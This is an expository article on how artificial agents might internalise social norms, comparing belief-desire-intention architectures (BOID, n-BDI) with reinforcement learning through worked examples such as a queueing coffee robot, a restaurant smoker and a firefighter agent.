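# Norm internalisation and moral judgment in artificial agents: belief-desire-intention models and reinforcement learning

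## Norms, belief-desire-intention agents and reinforcement learning

An artificial agent is a program or program-controlled robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Many agents work where people already have rules about how to behave, such as delivery robots that encounter queues and self-driving cars that drive in traffic. Researchers who work on norm internalisation and moral judgment in artificial agents study how to build a program that adopts a group's rules as its own and makes decisions people would judge to be right. They take their idea of a norm from philosophy and the social sciences. Their methods come mostly from two branches of artificial intelligence: belief-desire-intention (BDI) models, which give an agent explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over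 time.

### Social norms

A social norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do, which the members of a group follow and expect of one another. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction that enough people in the community both follow and demand of each other. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else.

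The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri draws the same distinction in *The Grammar of Society*, using tooth-brushing as an example. People brush their teeth whatever they think their neighbours do. But someone who expects co-workers to go by seniority in matters of pay will not ask for a salary in proportion to education. On Bicchieri's account, people prefer to obey a social norm on condition that they expect enough others to conform and believe that others think one ought to conform.

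A norm can also exist with no matching behaviour to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found almost none and missed the sharing norm that explained why the Ik hunted alone. Prohibitions raise a similar difficulty, because when people comply, there are no forbidden acts to observe.

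A sanction is a cost or benefit that others impose for breaking or keeping a norm, anything from gossip to ostracism. Writers disagree on how central sanctions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules, which typically show up in common patterns of behaviour that social sanctions help keep in place, while Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition, because a community might have a norm that it never needed to enforce. For the study of internalisation the looser definition is the better one: an agent that follows a norm as an end in itself needs no sanction to keep it in line. Compliance, by contrast, is behaviour that fits a norm, whatever the motive. (Malle and colleagues use the word more strictly, for agents that know the norm and follow it because others do and demand it.)

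Moral judgment, the evaluation of an action as right, wrong or permissible, is also a separate matter. Bicchieri points out that a moral rule, unlike a social norm, need not rest on expectations about other people. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong will probably still think so after learning that everyone around them is cruel. Some social norms are discriminatory, so an agent could comply perfectly with local norms and still do wrong.

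Norms can make actions obligatory, forbidden or permitted. These terms come from deontic logic, the logic of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines the other two in terms of obligation. An action is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. At the café, waiting in line is obligatory, pushing in is forbidden, and paying by card is permitted but optional.

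Deontic logic allows for agents violating obligations, since "it is obligatory to queue" does not imply that anyone queues. So a programmer who deletes "push in" from a robot's list of possible actions has added something closer to a constraint than a norm, because the robot can no longer violate it. Obligations sometimes conflict in everyday life, although the standard system of deontic logic assumes they never do. Malle and colleagues deal with conflict by grading a norm's demand from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), so that an agent that must break some norm can break the weaker one.

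### Belief-desire-intention agents

The BDI model began as a claim about human minds. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that many philosophers left out planning when they treated an intention as nothing more than a combination of desires and beliefs. People settle in advance on what they will do, sometimes choosing between options that their desires and beliefs rate as equally good, and the plan then guides what they do later. Intentions must also meet a stricter standard than desires. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing there is no time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

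A computer agent needs intentions because reasoning takes time, and the world may change before the agent has finished. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed an architecture in which an agent's existing plans reduce the reasoning it still has to do. For example, an agent that has decided to attend a meeting can focus on how to get there and filter out options that conflict with going. A second mechanism overrides the filter when something important enough comes up. The designer has to tune this mechanism so that the agent responds to serious problems without reconsidering its plans at every surprise, which would remove the benefit of planning.

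Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned this into a working software model. Their agent has three data structures and a queue of incoming events. Beliefs hold its information about the likely state of the world, and this information may be wrong. A belief can be as simple as a variable or a database entry, despite the psychological term. Desires hold the agent's objectives, which may conflict. Intentions hold the course of action it has currently chosen. The agent also has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold before the plan can start, and a body of actions and subgoals.

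Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that such an agent runs through. Take an office robot that has to bring a cup of coffee to a ten o'clock meeting:

1. **Perceive.** The robot's camera picks up a line of people at the café counter.
2. **Revise beliefs.** "The counter is free", left over from an earlier trip, conflicts with the new input. The robot deletes it and stores "there is a queue".
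3. **Generate desires.** From its beliefs and existing commitments the robot derives some options: buy coffee here, use the vending machine upstairs, recharge the battery.
4. **Commit to an intention.** Recharging would last past ten, so the filter removes it. The robot settles on the café and adopts a matching plan from its library: go to the end of the line, wait, order, carry the cup back.
5. **Act.** It carries out the first action and rolls to the end of the line.

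Rao and Georgeff's program ends each cycle by dropping whatever has succeeded or become impossible, then starts again. If the café's machine breaks down, the agent drops its intention to buy coffee there but keeps its desire for coffee, and the vending machine becomes an option again.

The designer decides how easily an agent gives up an intention. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A *single-minded* agent accepts new beliefs and gives up an intention when they require it, and an *open-minded* agent also gives it up when its desires change. Rao and Georgeff's main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Its scheduling agent was single-minded, so it kept to a landing order until it believed that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time. An agent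 following classical decision theory would have recalculated the whole sequence whenever the wind changed.

The coffee robot waits its turn because a programmer included "Go to the end of the line" as a step in its plan. None of its beliefs or desires is about a norm.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner can start with no plans. Bosello and Ricci's *From Programming Agents to Educating Agents* describes three signals that pass between the agent and its environment. The *state* is the information available to the agent, the *action* is what the agent does, and the *reward* is a single number it receives at each step. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and it learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Information missing from the state cannot affect the choice of action, so a robot whose state leaves out who arrived first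 cannot learn to respect the order of arrival.

The agent also has to try actions that look bad, or it would never discover which of them are good. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability.

Q-learning is a widely used method of this kind. It keeps an estimated value, Q, for each action in each state, and after every step it corrects one of these estimates:

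Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s is the state the agent was in, and a the action it took there.
- r is the reward it received.
- s′ is the state it landed in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in its table for any action a′ available there.
- γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.
- α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is the learning rate: how far one experience shifts the estimate.
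- The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value.

The bracket measures how wrong the old estimate was, and the agent corrects a fraction α of the error.

Bosello and Ricci test their own framework, which uses a close relative of Q-learning called SARSA, on an agent that gets +10 for reaching a target cell in a grid and −1 for every other step. The same scheme suits the coffee robot, with +10 for picking up the cup. Suppose it faces a queue and tries pushing in. Its current estimate for that action is 2. The step costs 1 and puts the robot at the counter, where its best action has the value 8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9:

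2 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 8 − 2) = 2 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 4.1

With repetition, the value of pushing in rises towards 6.2. If reaching the counter takes three steps from the back of the line but only one by pushing in, joining the back has a value of only about 3.1, so the robot learns to push in.

If customers complain when the robot pushes in, and each complaint subtracts 5 points from its reward, the value of pushing in settles at 1.2 and the robot learns to queue. With a milder penalty of 3 points, pushing in would stay slightly ahead of queueing, at 3.2. Sanctions usually reach a learner this way, as one more number in the reward sum. If the customers later stop complaining, the robot will go on queueing for a while because it rarely tries pushing in. An onlooker could easily mistake this for an internalised norm, but after a few random attempts at pushing in without a penalty, the robot will stop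 queueing.

Q-learning is *model-free*, which means it estimates the value of actions directly from past reward. A *model-based* learner uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Many simulations of norms use a small game in place of a café. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The exact payoffs vary from study to study. A common set is the following, with the row player's payoff first:

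| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

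Bicchieri counts this among the mixed-motive games, which combine a conflict of interest with a chance of joint gain, and argues that social norms turn such games into coordination games. Suppose, for example, that each player counts defecting on a cooperator as a loss of 3. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, while defecting on a defector is still worth 1, against 0 for cooperating. Each player now does best by doing what the other does, so their choices depend on what they expect of each other. If the expectation of cooperation fails, Bicchieri says, people go back to playing the original game.

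Repetition can produce cooperation without any norm. If a partner starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, and future payoffs have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, cooperating for ever is worth 30 and defecting for ever is worth 14. A Q-learner whose state includes the last round can learn from its payoffs alone that cooperating is worth more. High rates of cooperation in a simulation are therefore weak evidence that its agents have adopted a norm.

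### Why researchers join the two

A programmer can look up which belief and which goal led a BDI agent to which plan, but somebody has to write the plans. Rao and Georgeff saw that as a strength, and for their customers it was one. In an air-combat simulator, replacing Fortran rules with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day. Norms are harder to write down because there are so many and most apply only in particular settings. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds that the exceptions to a norm, and the exceptions to those exceptions, may be even harder to supply by hand. Systems built on explicit norms also tend to struggle in large,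 uncertain environments where the effects of an action are unclear.

A learner handles such environments better, and nobody has to specify each case. But it has no explicit representation of a norm. In the robot's table, the value of 1.2 for pushing in combines the time saved and the customers' anger, and no entry records that queueing is required. Alcaraz doubts that anyone can reliably determine which norm such a system would favour in a conflict, or whether it would break one deliberately.

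Some designs therefore combine explicit reasoning with learning. Alcaraz describes a learner that will do anything for reward and a separate reasoning component that holds the norms and advises it, as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio. Bosello and Ricci instead put the learning inside a BDI agent. The programmer writes some plans and leaves others for the agent to learn, and the reward comes from rules that the agent applies to its own beliefs. A person still has to supply the norms in the first design and the reward rules in the second. Agiollo and Omicini report dozens of new frameworks a year that add machine learning, including large language models, to BDI agents, though they worry that designers who start from a powerful model come to treat explicit beliefs and goals as unnecessary.

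## What it means to internalise a norm

*Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) defines norm internalisation as a mental process that takes a social norm as input and outputs a new terminal goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. An agent that has internalised a norm therefore complies whether or not it expects a sanction. The coffee robot, by contrast, keeps queueing for a while after customers stop complaining only because its estimate of the penalty for pushing in is out of date.

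The word "terminal" excludes goals that an agent adopts only as a means to something else. For example, a robot might adopt the goal of queueing only so that customers will leave it alone. In *Internalizing Norms*, Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2010) speak only of "new goals", which is too loose, because a threat also gives an agent a new goal. Neither definition requires the norm to be good.

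### The belief behind the goal

Andrighetto and colleagues work with BDI-type agents, so they can say which belief supports which goal. A normative belief is an agent's belief that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain agents in a certain context. A driver approaching a red light might believe that a norm requires drivers to stop, that it applies to her, and that drivers who break it are fined. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that the norm has no effect on what she does unless she holds the first two beliefs, while the belief about the fine is optional.

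Beliefs like these can produce a normative goal, which is a goal to do something because the agent believes a norm prescribes it. The goal lasts only as long as the belief that supports it. Someone who wants to go to the beach tomorrow because she expects sunshine will lose interest if she stops expecting it. Ordinarily, the driver's goal of stopping depends on her belief about the fine, which she weighs against the time she would save. Once she has internalised the norm, the goal depends only on her belief that the norm exists.

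This goal is terminal even though the driver would drop it on learning that the law had changed, because a goal can depend on a belief without being a means to anything. Someone can want to sunbathe for its own sake, for example, but only if they believe the sun is shining. Bicchieri's norm-followers, who prefer to obey a norm provided they expect others to, can therefore count as having internalised it.

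Guilt is a harder case. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who says that internal sanctions such as shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem partly enforce internalised norms. An agent that queued only to escape guilt would be queueing as a means to an end. But people rarely feel guilty about breaking a rule they do not care about, so guilt looks more like a consequence of having the goal than a substitute for it. Andrighetto and colleagues leave emotions out of their model.

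The definition distinguishes internalisation from complying out of fear, imitation or habit. A driver who stops at a red light out of fear drives on if she learns that the traffic camera is broken. An imitator stops because the cars ahead have stopped. He needs no normative belief, so he copies optional behaviour, such as putting milk in coffee, as readily as behaviour that people demand. A driver with a habit brakes because she has braked at red lights thousands of times, and she may have no goal in mind. In ordinary conditions, all three stop, as does a driver who has internalised the norm.

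### Rival accounts

The sociologist John Finley Scott explained internalisation as a result of reinforcement. As Andrighetto and colleagues report his theory, rewards and punishments train people into robust compliance, which lasts as long as the group never completely abandons its sanctions.

Andrighetto and colleagues object that Scott's position conflicts with the view that people can internalise a norm so fully that they need no social enforcement. This objection is weak, because that is the very view Scott denies. They also cite evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Players are guided by fairness even when nobody is watching.

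This evidence is weaker than it looks. A proposer has a selfish reason to be fair, because the other player can reject a low offer. A laboratory session is also short compared with the years the players have spent facing disapproval for being unfair, so Scott could say that the effects of that training had not yet worn off.

The reinforcement view also has some support from psychology. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews evidence that reinforcement learning plays a major part in how people acquire norms. In some experiments, adults rated faces or music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment, much as gaining or losing something tangible would. This supports Scott's account of how people internalise norms, but leaves open whether an internalised norm needs sanctions to persist.

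Joshua Epstein, who simulates societies with artificial agents, thinks of internalisation as learning not to think about norms. When he gets dressed in the morning, for example, it never occurs to him to spend the day naked. People copy the majority, and the more often they have done something, the more likely they are to do it again.

This makes internalisation hard to distinguish from imitation that has become habit. Andrighetto and colleagues ask what difference remains between a habit and an act done from a sense of duty. They also ask how a driver who stops at red lights without thinking moves on when a police officer waves her through. If she has learned not to think about the norm, something must still notice the officer, interrupt the routine and decide which instruction takes priority, and Epstein's account includes no such mechanism. Andrighetto and colleagues accept that compliance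 can become automatic, especially where people often face the same problem with little time to decide, but they want a model in which the agent can take back control.

Gintis argues that as early human societies became more complex, their environment changed too fast for genes alone to keep people's goals in line with what helped them survive and reproduce. Genetic change would have taken orders of magnitude longer. The capacity to take on new goals from one's group solved this problem.

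Andrighetto and colleagues find Gintis's theory extremely interesting but object that it deals with distant causes and leaves out what happens in the mind. The objection seems right, but his theory could still be true alongside Scott's or theirs, because it explains why people can internalise norms, while they and Scott disagree about how internalisation works. The theory is of little use for building an artificial agent, which has no evolutionary past and needs a mechanism.

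### How deep a norm can go

Andrighetto and colleagues treat internalisation as a gradual process with different levels. At the shallowest level, the agent has an internalised normative goal, meaning that it complies because it believes the norm exists and no longer because of sanctions. At an intermediate level, the norm has become an ordinary goal, which the agent would pursue even without that belief. At the deepest level, the agent complies automatically when it perceives a triggering event, without making a decision.

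Someone who gives up meat because her community holds that eating animals is wrong has a normative goal at first. If she changed her mind about the rule, she would go back to eating meat. After some years she comes to dislike the taste, and her goal becomes an ordinary one, since she would now avoid meat even if everyone she knew dropped the rule. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a smoker quits because of a norm, finds after a few days that food tastes better, and then has a reason to stay off cigarettes that does not depend on the norm.

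The vegetarian's compliance is more robust than before, but she probably no longer follows the norm as an end in itself. She would not object to soup made with meat stock she could not taste, whereas a vegetarian with a normative goal would refuse it. At this level the norm seems to have become a preference. "Deeper" therefore describes how little her behaviour now depends on beliefs about norms and sanctions, and the word is misleading if it suggests a stronger commitment to the norm.

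The red light is a better test of the automatic level. A driver with a normative goal has no difficulty when an officer waves her through. She believes that drivers must stop at red, but also that an officer's signal overrides the light, and she acts on the second belief. A driver who stops automatically brakes before she thinks, so to drive on she has to block the routine and decide. In Andrighetto and colleagues' account, other events can block an automatic action until the agent has dealt with them, and then the routine resumes. For example, a driver may move through a red light to let an ambulance pass.

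A simple Q-learner handles the officer worse. If its state records only the colour of the light, it stops, because officers do not exist for it. If its state includes officers but it has never met one at a red light, it has no experience from which to value driving on. It could learn to obey officers in time, but only by trying. The levels are therefore reversible in an agent that still has its normative beliefs in the background, and this is a large part of the case for using a BDI architecture. (EMIL-I-A, the agent that Andrighetto and colleagues built, switches between calculating and complying automatically.)

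### Compliance after the fines end

An agent can learn to comply with a norm without internalising it. Suppose a Q-learning agent repeatedly chooses between complying, for a reward of 3, and violating, for a reward of 5 minus a penalty of 4. Each choice has no effect on later ones, so the future-reward term drops out of the Q-learning formula. After long training, the agent values complying at 3 and violating at 5 − 4 = 1, so it complies.

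Then the fines stop. The learner finds out only when it happens to try violating. Each time, it receives 5 and corrects its estimate by the Q-learning formula, so after n unpunished violations the estimate is

Q(violate) = 5 − 4 × (1 − α)ⁿ

With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimated value of violating is about 2.87 after six violations, still below the 3 for complying. After the seventh it is 5 − 4 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 3.09, and the learner switches. If it tries violating once in every 100 steps, the switch comes about 700 steps after the last fine. Someone who watched only the first 500 of those steps would see the agent comply 99% of the time with no sanctions in force.

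The length of this period depends on the learning algorithm's settings. With α = 0.5 the learner needs two violations, or about 200 steps. With α = 0.01 it needs 69, or about 6,900 steps. A learner will comply forever if it never explores or if its programmers switched off its learning after training. Long compliance without sanctions is therefore poor evidence of internalisation unless we know how fast the agent learns and how often it tries the alternative.

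Now suppose a second agent counts breaking the norm as a loss of 4 in its own reward, fine or no fine. Each unpunished violation is still worth 5 − 4 = 1 to it. Its estimate stays at 1 after seven violations or seven thousand, and it keeps complying. This is the nearest thing in a reinforcement learner to a norm that has become an end in itself. (If a programmer wrote the loss in from the start, the agent has the result of internalisation without having gone through the process.)

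A single violation does not show that an agent has failed to internalise the norm, since even this agent will violate it if the temptation is large enough. If violating paid 8, it would be worth 8 − 4 = 4, more than the 3 for complying. An agent that counted a violation as a loss of only 1 would violate the norm at the original payoffs. Similarly, a person may sincerely believe in telling the truth and still lie to spare a friend.

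This makes internalisation hard to measure. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats intrinsic motivation as a matter of degree, usually mixed with other motives, and suggests measuring it by how sensitive compliance is to outside reward. An agent with a sincere but weak commitment would score badly on this measure, because a modest bribe would sway it. The smallest fine that keeps the agent compliant once it has had time to learn might be more informative. The agent in the example needs a fine of more than 2 with no internal loss, more than 1 with an internal loss of 1, and none with an internal loss of 4.

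### Where in a learner a norm could act

The two agents behave identically for hundreds of steps because the norm affects different parts of their decisions. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, use this idea to organise the leading psychological explanations of why people comply with norms. They place these explanations within the reinforcement learning framework and look for the variables in a decision that a norm might alter.

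Applied to the fine, the approach gives several candidates. A norm could change the consequences an agent predicts, if the agent is a model-based learner that expects to pay for violations. It could leave its mark on the stored value of an action, as in the model-free Q-learner. It could change the reward itself, as in the agent that counts a violation as a loss. Or it could remove violating from the options the agent considers, which is how Epstein gets dressed in the morning. The predictions differ once the fines end:

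| What the norm changes | The agent hears that fines have ended | The agent then violates many times unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted consequences | Violates at once | Goes on violating |
| Stored value of the action | Goes on complying | Switches to violating |
| Reward | Goes on complying | Returns to complying |
| Options considered | Goes on complying | Does not arise, unless someone forces it to violate |

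Telling the agent that the fines have ended distinguishes the first row from the rest, but not a Q-learner from an agent that has internalised the norm, because a Q-learner cannot use this information. Distinguishing those two requires the agent to experience violating the norm without a fine.

In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, Calcott and Cushman draw a related distinction between two models of how people respond to others' moral judgments. In the first, social influence temporarily alters a choice without changing the underlying values. In the second, social feedback changes the values themselves. An imitator fits the first model, so its compliance should disappear when there is nobody to copy.

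A behavioural test of internalisation therefore has to rule out other explanations for compliance. The experimenter would have to end the sanctions, tell the agent, and then have it violate the norm often enough for its stored values to reflect the change. Other agents should be absent or breaking the norm themselves, so that imitation cannot explain the result. An agent whose commitment is conditional on what others do might also stop complying then, so a failure in this part is hard to interpret. The test should also include a case where the norm is clearly overridden, like the officer at the red light, to check whether the agent is only following a routine. It would also help to observe how the agent responds when others break the norm. Andrighetto and colleagues expect agents that have internalised a norm to reproach violators, although an agent may also do that because it benefits when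 others comply.

The test needs a comparison in which the norm is missing, which Morris and Cushman complain that many experiments on people lack. Several studies found that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. This might mean that following norms is a habit, or only that people's first impulse is generous. To tell which, an experimenter would have to vary both the time pressure and the presence of the norm. One study tried to instil a norm of competition in some participants and found that they, too, cooperated more under time pressure. But the competitive and cooperative groups' average contributions differed by only about one cent out of forty, so the participants had probably never adopted the competitive norm.

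### Normative and arbitrary pressure

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), a proposal about AI agents that meet on the open internet, compares how an agent responds to two kinds of social pressure. It draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that people conform to an internalised norm because conforming has become satisfying in itself. Ruan argues that some of an AI agent's internal states might play the same role as this satisfaction, without claiming that the agent feels it. Ruan sets three criteria for such states: they must cause the agent's responses to norms, they must persist from one context to another, and people must be able to examine them with tools for inspecting a model's internals.

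Ruan then proposes three tests:

- **Resistance.** The agent should hold to a norm when someone tries to talk or trick it into breaking the norm, and should do so more firmly the more thorough its earlier training was.
- **Consistency.** It should behave the same way in situations unlike those it met in training.
- **Discrimination.** It should respond differently to pressure that appeals to a norm than to arbitrary pressure.

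Ruan says that each test corresponds to one of the criteria, but the third does not fit, because whether an agent distinguishes normative from arbitrary pressure has little to do with whether anyone can inspect its internal states. For the resistance test, Ruan expects an agent that merely complies to revert quickly when the person who trained it is absent, but the Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.01 merely complies and does not revert quickly.

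The discrimination test adds to the fines example because a Q-learner with no concept of a norm should respond the same way to two kinds of pressure that carry equal penalties. Ruan cites early data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 770,000 registered accounts. In a sample of 5,712, agents responded selectively to replies that enforced a norm, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the effect was small, with a φ of about 0.09 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how agents responded. Ruan calls it "proto-social", and even that may overstate it. Language models learn from text in which people react to "you must not do that" differently from other remarks, so an agent could reproduce the difference without having any goal of following the norm.

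*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents in auditing, uses social psychology's standard distinction between informational influence, which is accepting what others say as evidence about the world, and normative influence, which is conforming to what they expect. A junior auditor who gives way to a superior to keep the superior's approval is under normative influence in this sense. But approval is an external reward, so an agent that yields to keep it has not internalised anything.

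Most experiments on language models have not separated these motives. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that many of them use questions with a correct answer, where agreeing with the majority may be a sensible use of information. In one study, the chance that a model changed its opinion rose sharply once enough of its peers disagreed with it, and the threshold varied greatly between models. Few designs separately vary whether the answer is public, whether anyone will evaluate it and how the agents are related.

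A fair version of Ruan's discrimination test would need that kind of control. The same number of agents, with the same standing, could press an agent equally hard either to follow a norm, such as labelling its advertisements, or to do something arbitrary, such as beginning every post with the letter B. The agent would answer in private, so that its reputation was not at stake. If it still gave way only to the first demand, it was probably not seeking approval, though it might just think labelling more useful. Ruan concludes that if agents failed all three tests, order among them would have to depend on external sanctions and on holding the people behind them accountable.

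## Obligations inside a belief-desire-intention agent

A driver who has internalised the rule about red lights has a normative belief and a goal that depends on it. Anyone who programs such a driver has to decide where to store the rule. The best-known normative BDI agent has a separate component for obligations. Its designers decided against the simplest option, which is to store obligations among the desires, so that the coffee robot's list of goals would include both "fetch coffee" and "wait in line".

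### The case for a separate component

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations to the usual beliefs, desires and intentions, in order to model an agent that could break a rule. Programmers had seldom represented norms explicitly, because a program was supposed to model ideal behaviour and never violate its rules. But an autonomous agent may have desires that outweigh its obligations, and if two obligations conflict, it has to drop one.

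Neumann (2010), who compared BOID with research on how people acquire norms, also gives a logical reason for storing desires and obligations separately. A smoker may want a cigarette after dinner in a restaurant that forbids smoking. If "smoke" and "do not smoke" are in the same store, the store contains a contradiction, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including ones unrelated to smoking. With separate stores, the agent can compare the desire with the obligation and choose between them.

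This argument is weaker than it seems, because a BDI agent's desires can conflict with each other. Broersen and colleagues' own list of conflicts includes someone who desires both to smoke and to be healthy. One store would be enough for both desires and obligations if each entry were labelled with its source. In *Nu-BDI* (2012), Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues put norms in the belief base to avoid adding a component, and their agent can still break a norm. A BDI agent needs some record of which of its motives are obligations. A separate component is a convenient way to keep that record, and it lets the designer rank obligations against desires with a single setting.

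### How BOID decides

Each BOID component contains if-then rules. A rule applies when its condition is among the agent's conclusions so far and its own conclusion does not contradict any of them. Every rule has a priority number, and if several apply, the agent uses the one with the lowest number. All the rules in one component rank above or below all the rules in another, so the numbers put the components in order. The calculation runs as follows:

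1. Start with the observations, which no rule can override.
2. Apply belief rules until none of them adds anything.
3. Move to the next component in the order and apply one rule.
4. Go back to the beliefs, because the new conclusion may have consequences.
5. Stop when no rule in any component adds anything, and pass the finished set of conclusions, called an *extension*, to a planner.

(The published definition leaves out the requirement that a rule add something new. Taken literally, it would have the agent apply its first rule for ever.)

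Suppose the smoker observes that he is in a restaurant and that dinner is over. He has five rules:

- Belief 1: if I am in a restaurant, I am in a no-smoking area.
- Belief 2: if I smoke, I will annoy the next table.
- Obligation 1: if I am in a no-smoking area, I must not smoke.
- Obligation 2: if I annoy people, I must apologise.
- Desire: if dinner is over, I want to smoke.

| | Social order: beliefs, obligations, desires | Selfish order: beliefs, desires, obligations |
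|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | Belief 1 adds "no-smoking area" | Belief 1 adds "no-smoking area" |
| **Second component** | Obligation 1 adds "do not smoke" | The desire adds "smoke" |
| **Beliefs again** | Nothing new | Belief 2 adds "next table annoyed" |
| **Third component** | "Do not smoke" blocks the desire | "Smoke" blocks Obligation 1, but Obligation 2 adds "apologise" |
| **Outcome** | He does not smoke | He smokes and apologises |

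The selfish smoker breaks one obligation and keeps another that arises only because he broke the first. His final set of conclusions does not record the violation, although a programmer could easily make the agent list the obligations it overrode.

Intentions matter when the agent has already made a decision. If the smoker resolved at home not to smoke that evening, an agent that puts intentions ahead of both desires and obligations will refrain, even if it ranks desires above obligations. An onlooker would see compliance, but the obligation would have played no part in it. Broersen and colleagues consider only six of the 24 possible orders of beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, those that put beliefs first. An agent that put desires first would be prone to wishful thinking, such as planning a long holiday while believing that it could not get time off work.

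The agent works out consequences before it commits because some obligations depend on what it decides. In an example that Broersen and colleagues borrow, Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but cannot do both. If Al does not intend to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. This duty arises only once Al decides not to do the task, but it should influence that decision. For such cases, a fuller version of BOID builds several complete extensions and selects one. Broersen and colleagues suggest selecting at random or taking the largest, among other methods, but admit that every option has drawbacks, so the design gives the agent little guidance in the cases that most require judgment.

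### Norms that come in degrees

BOID's ranking of components is all or nothing. A selfish agent will put a passing whim above the most important rule it has. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, proposed an alternative in 2010 called n-BDI, in which beliefs, desires, intentions and norms all have a degree between 0 and 1. They write a norm as a tuple, an ordered list of six parts. For the restaurant these could be:

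- Type: prohibition.
- Condition, meaning what the norm requires or forbids: smoking.
- Activation: the agent enters a restaurant.
- Expiry: the agent leaves it.
- Sanction: a fine.
- Reward: none.

When the agent believes a norm's activation condition holds and its expiry condition does not, it creates an *instance* of the norm, which binds the agent in the present situation. The instance's degree combines the agent's certainty about those beliefs, the norm's own degree and the agent's motivation to comply. If instances conflict, the agent works out which beliefs and norms support or oppose one another and keeps the most coherent set.

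The remaining instances then change what the agent wants. For each state of affairs, the agent has a degree of desire and a degree of aversion, which together cannot exceed 1. An obligation raises the desire and a prohibition raises the aversion. Suppose the smoker's desire to smoke is 0.6, his aversion is 0.1 and the prohibition has a degree of 0.7:

- New aversion = max(0.7, 0.1) = 0.7
- New desire = min(0.6, 1 − 0.7) = 0.3

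In BOID, an obligation overrides the social smoker's desire for a cigarette without weakening it, whereas in Criado and colleagues' model the desire itself falls by half. They call this change norm internalisation and concede that their version is simplistic. They give no rule for restoring the old values when a norm expires, so it is unclear whether the smoker's desire stays weaker or recovers after he leaves and the norm no longer applies.

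*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2014) changed how the agent decides whether to comply with a norm. Its example is a firefighter in a burning building who is obliged to abandon a rescue if it becomes too risky, though nobody punishes or rewards the choice.

1. Three experts tell the agent how important the norm is: 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to the outlier and arrives at a norm salience of 0.64.
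2. It is 50% sure that the rescue is risky and certain that it is acting as a firefighter, so the norm's relevance is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
3. It compares the consequences of obeying and disobeying. It is indifferent to leaving as such, but leaving gives it a 50% chance of survival, which it values at 1. The weighted average is (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33. Staying gives it a 25% chance of saving another victim, which it also values at 1, for an average of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Its willingness to comply is the difference, 0.13.
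4. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the agent forms a desire to leave with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13 ≈ 0.04. It drops its plan to continue and walks out.

Criado and colleagues do not explain why a desire of 0.04 prevails over the agent's desire of 1 to save the victims. A more serious problem for internalisation is that the norm has no weight of its own in the third step. Salience affects only the strength of the new desire once the agent has decided to comply. An agent with nothing to gain or lose would have a willingness of zero and would ignore the norm, however salient it was. The firefighter leaves because it wants to live, so its compliance is a means to an end.

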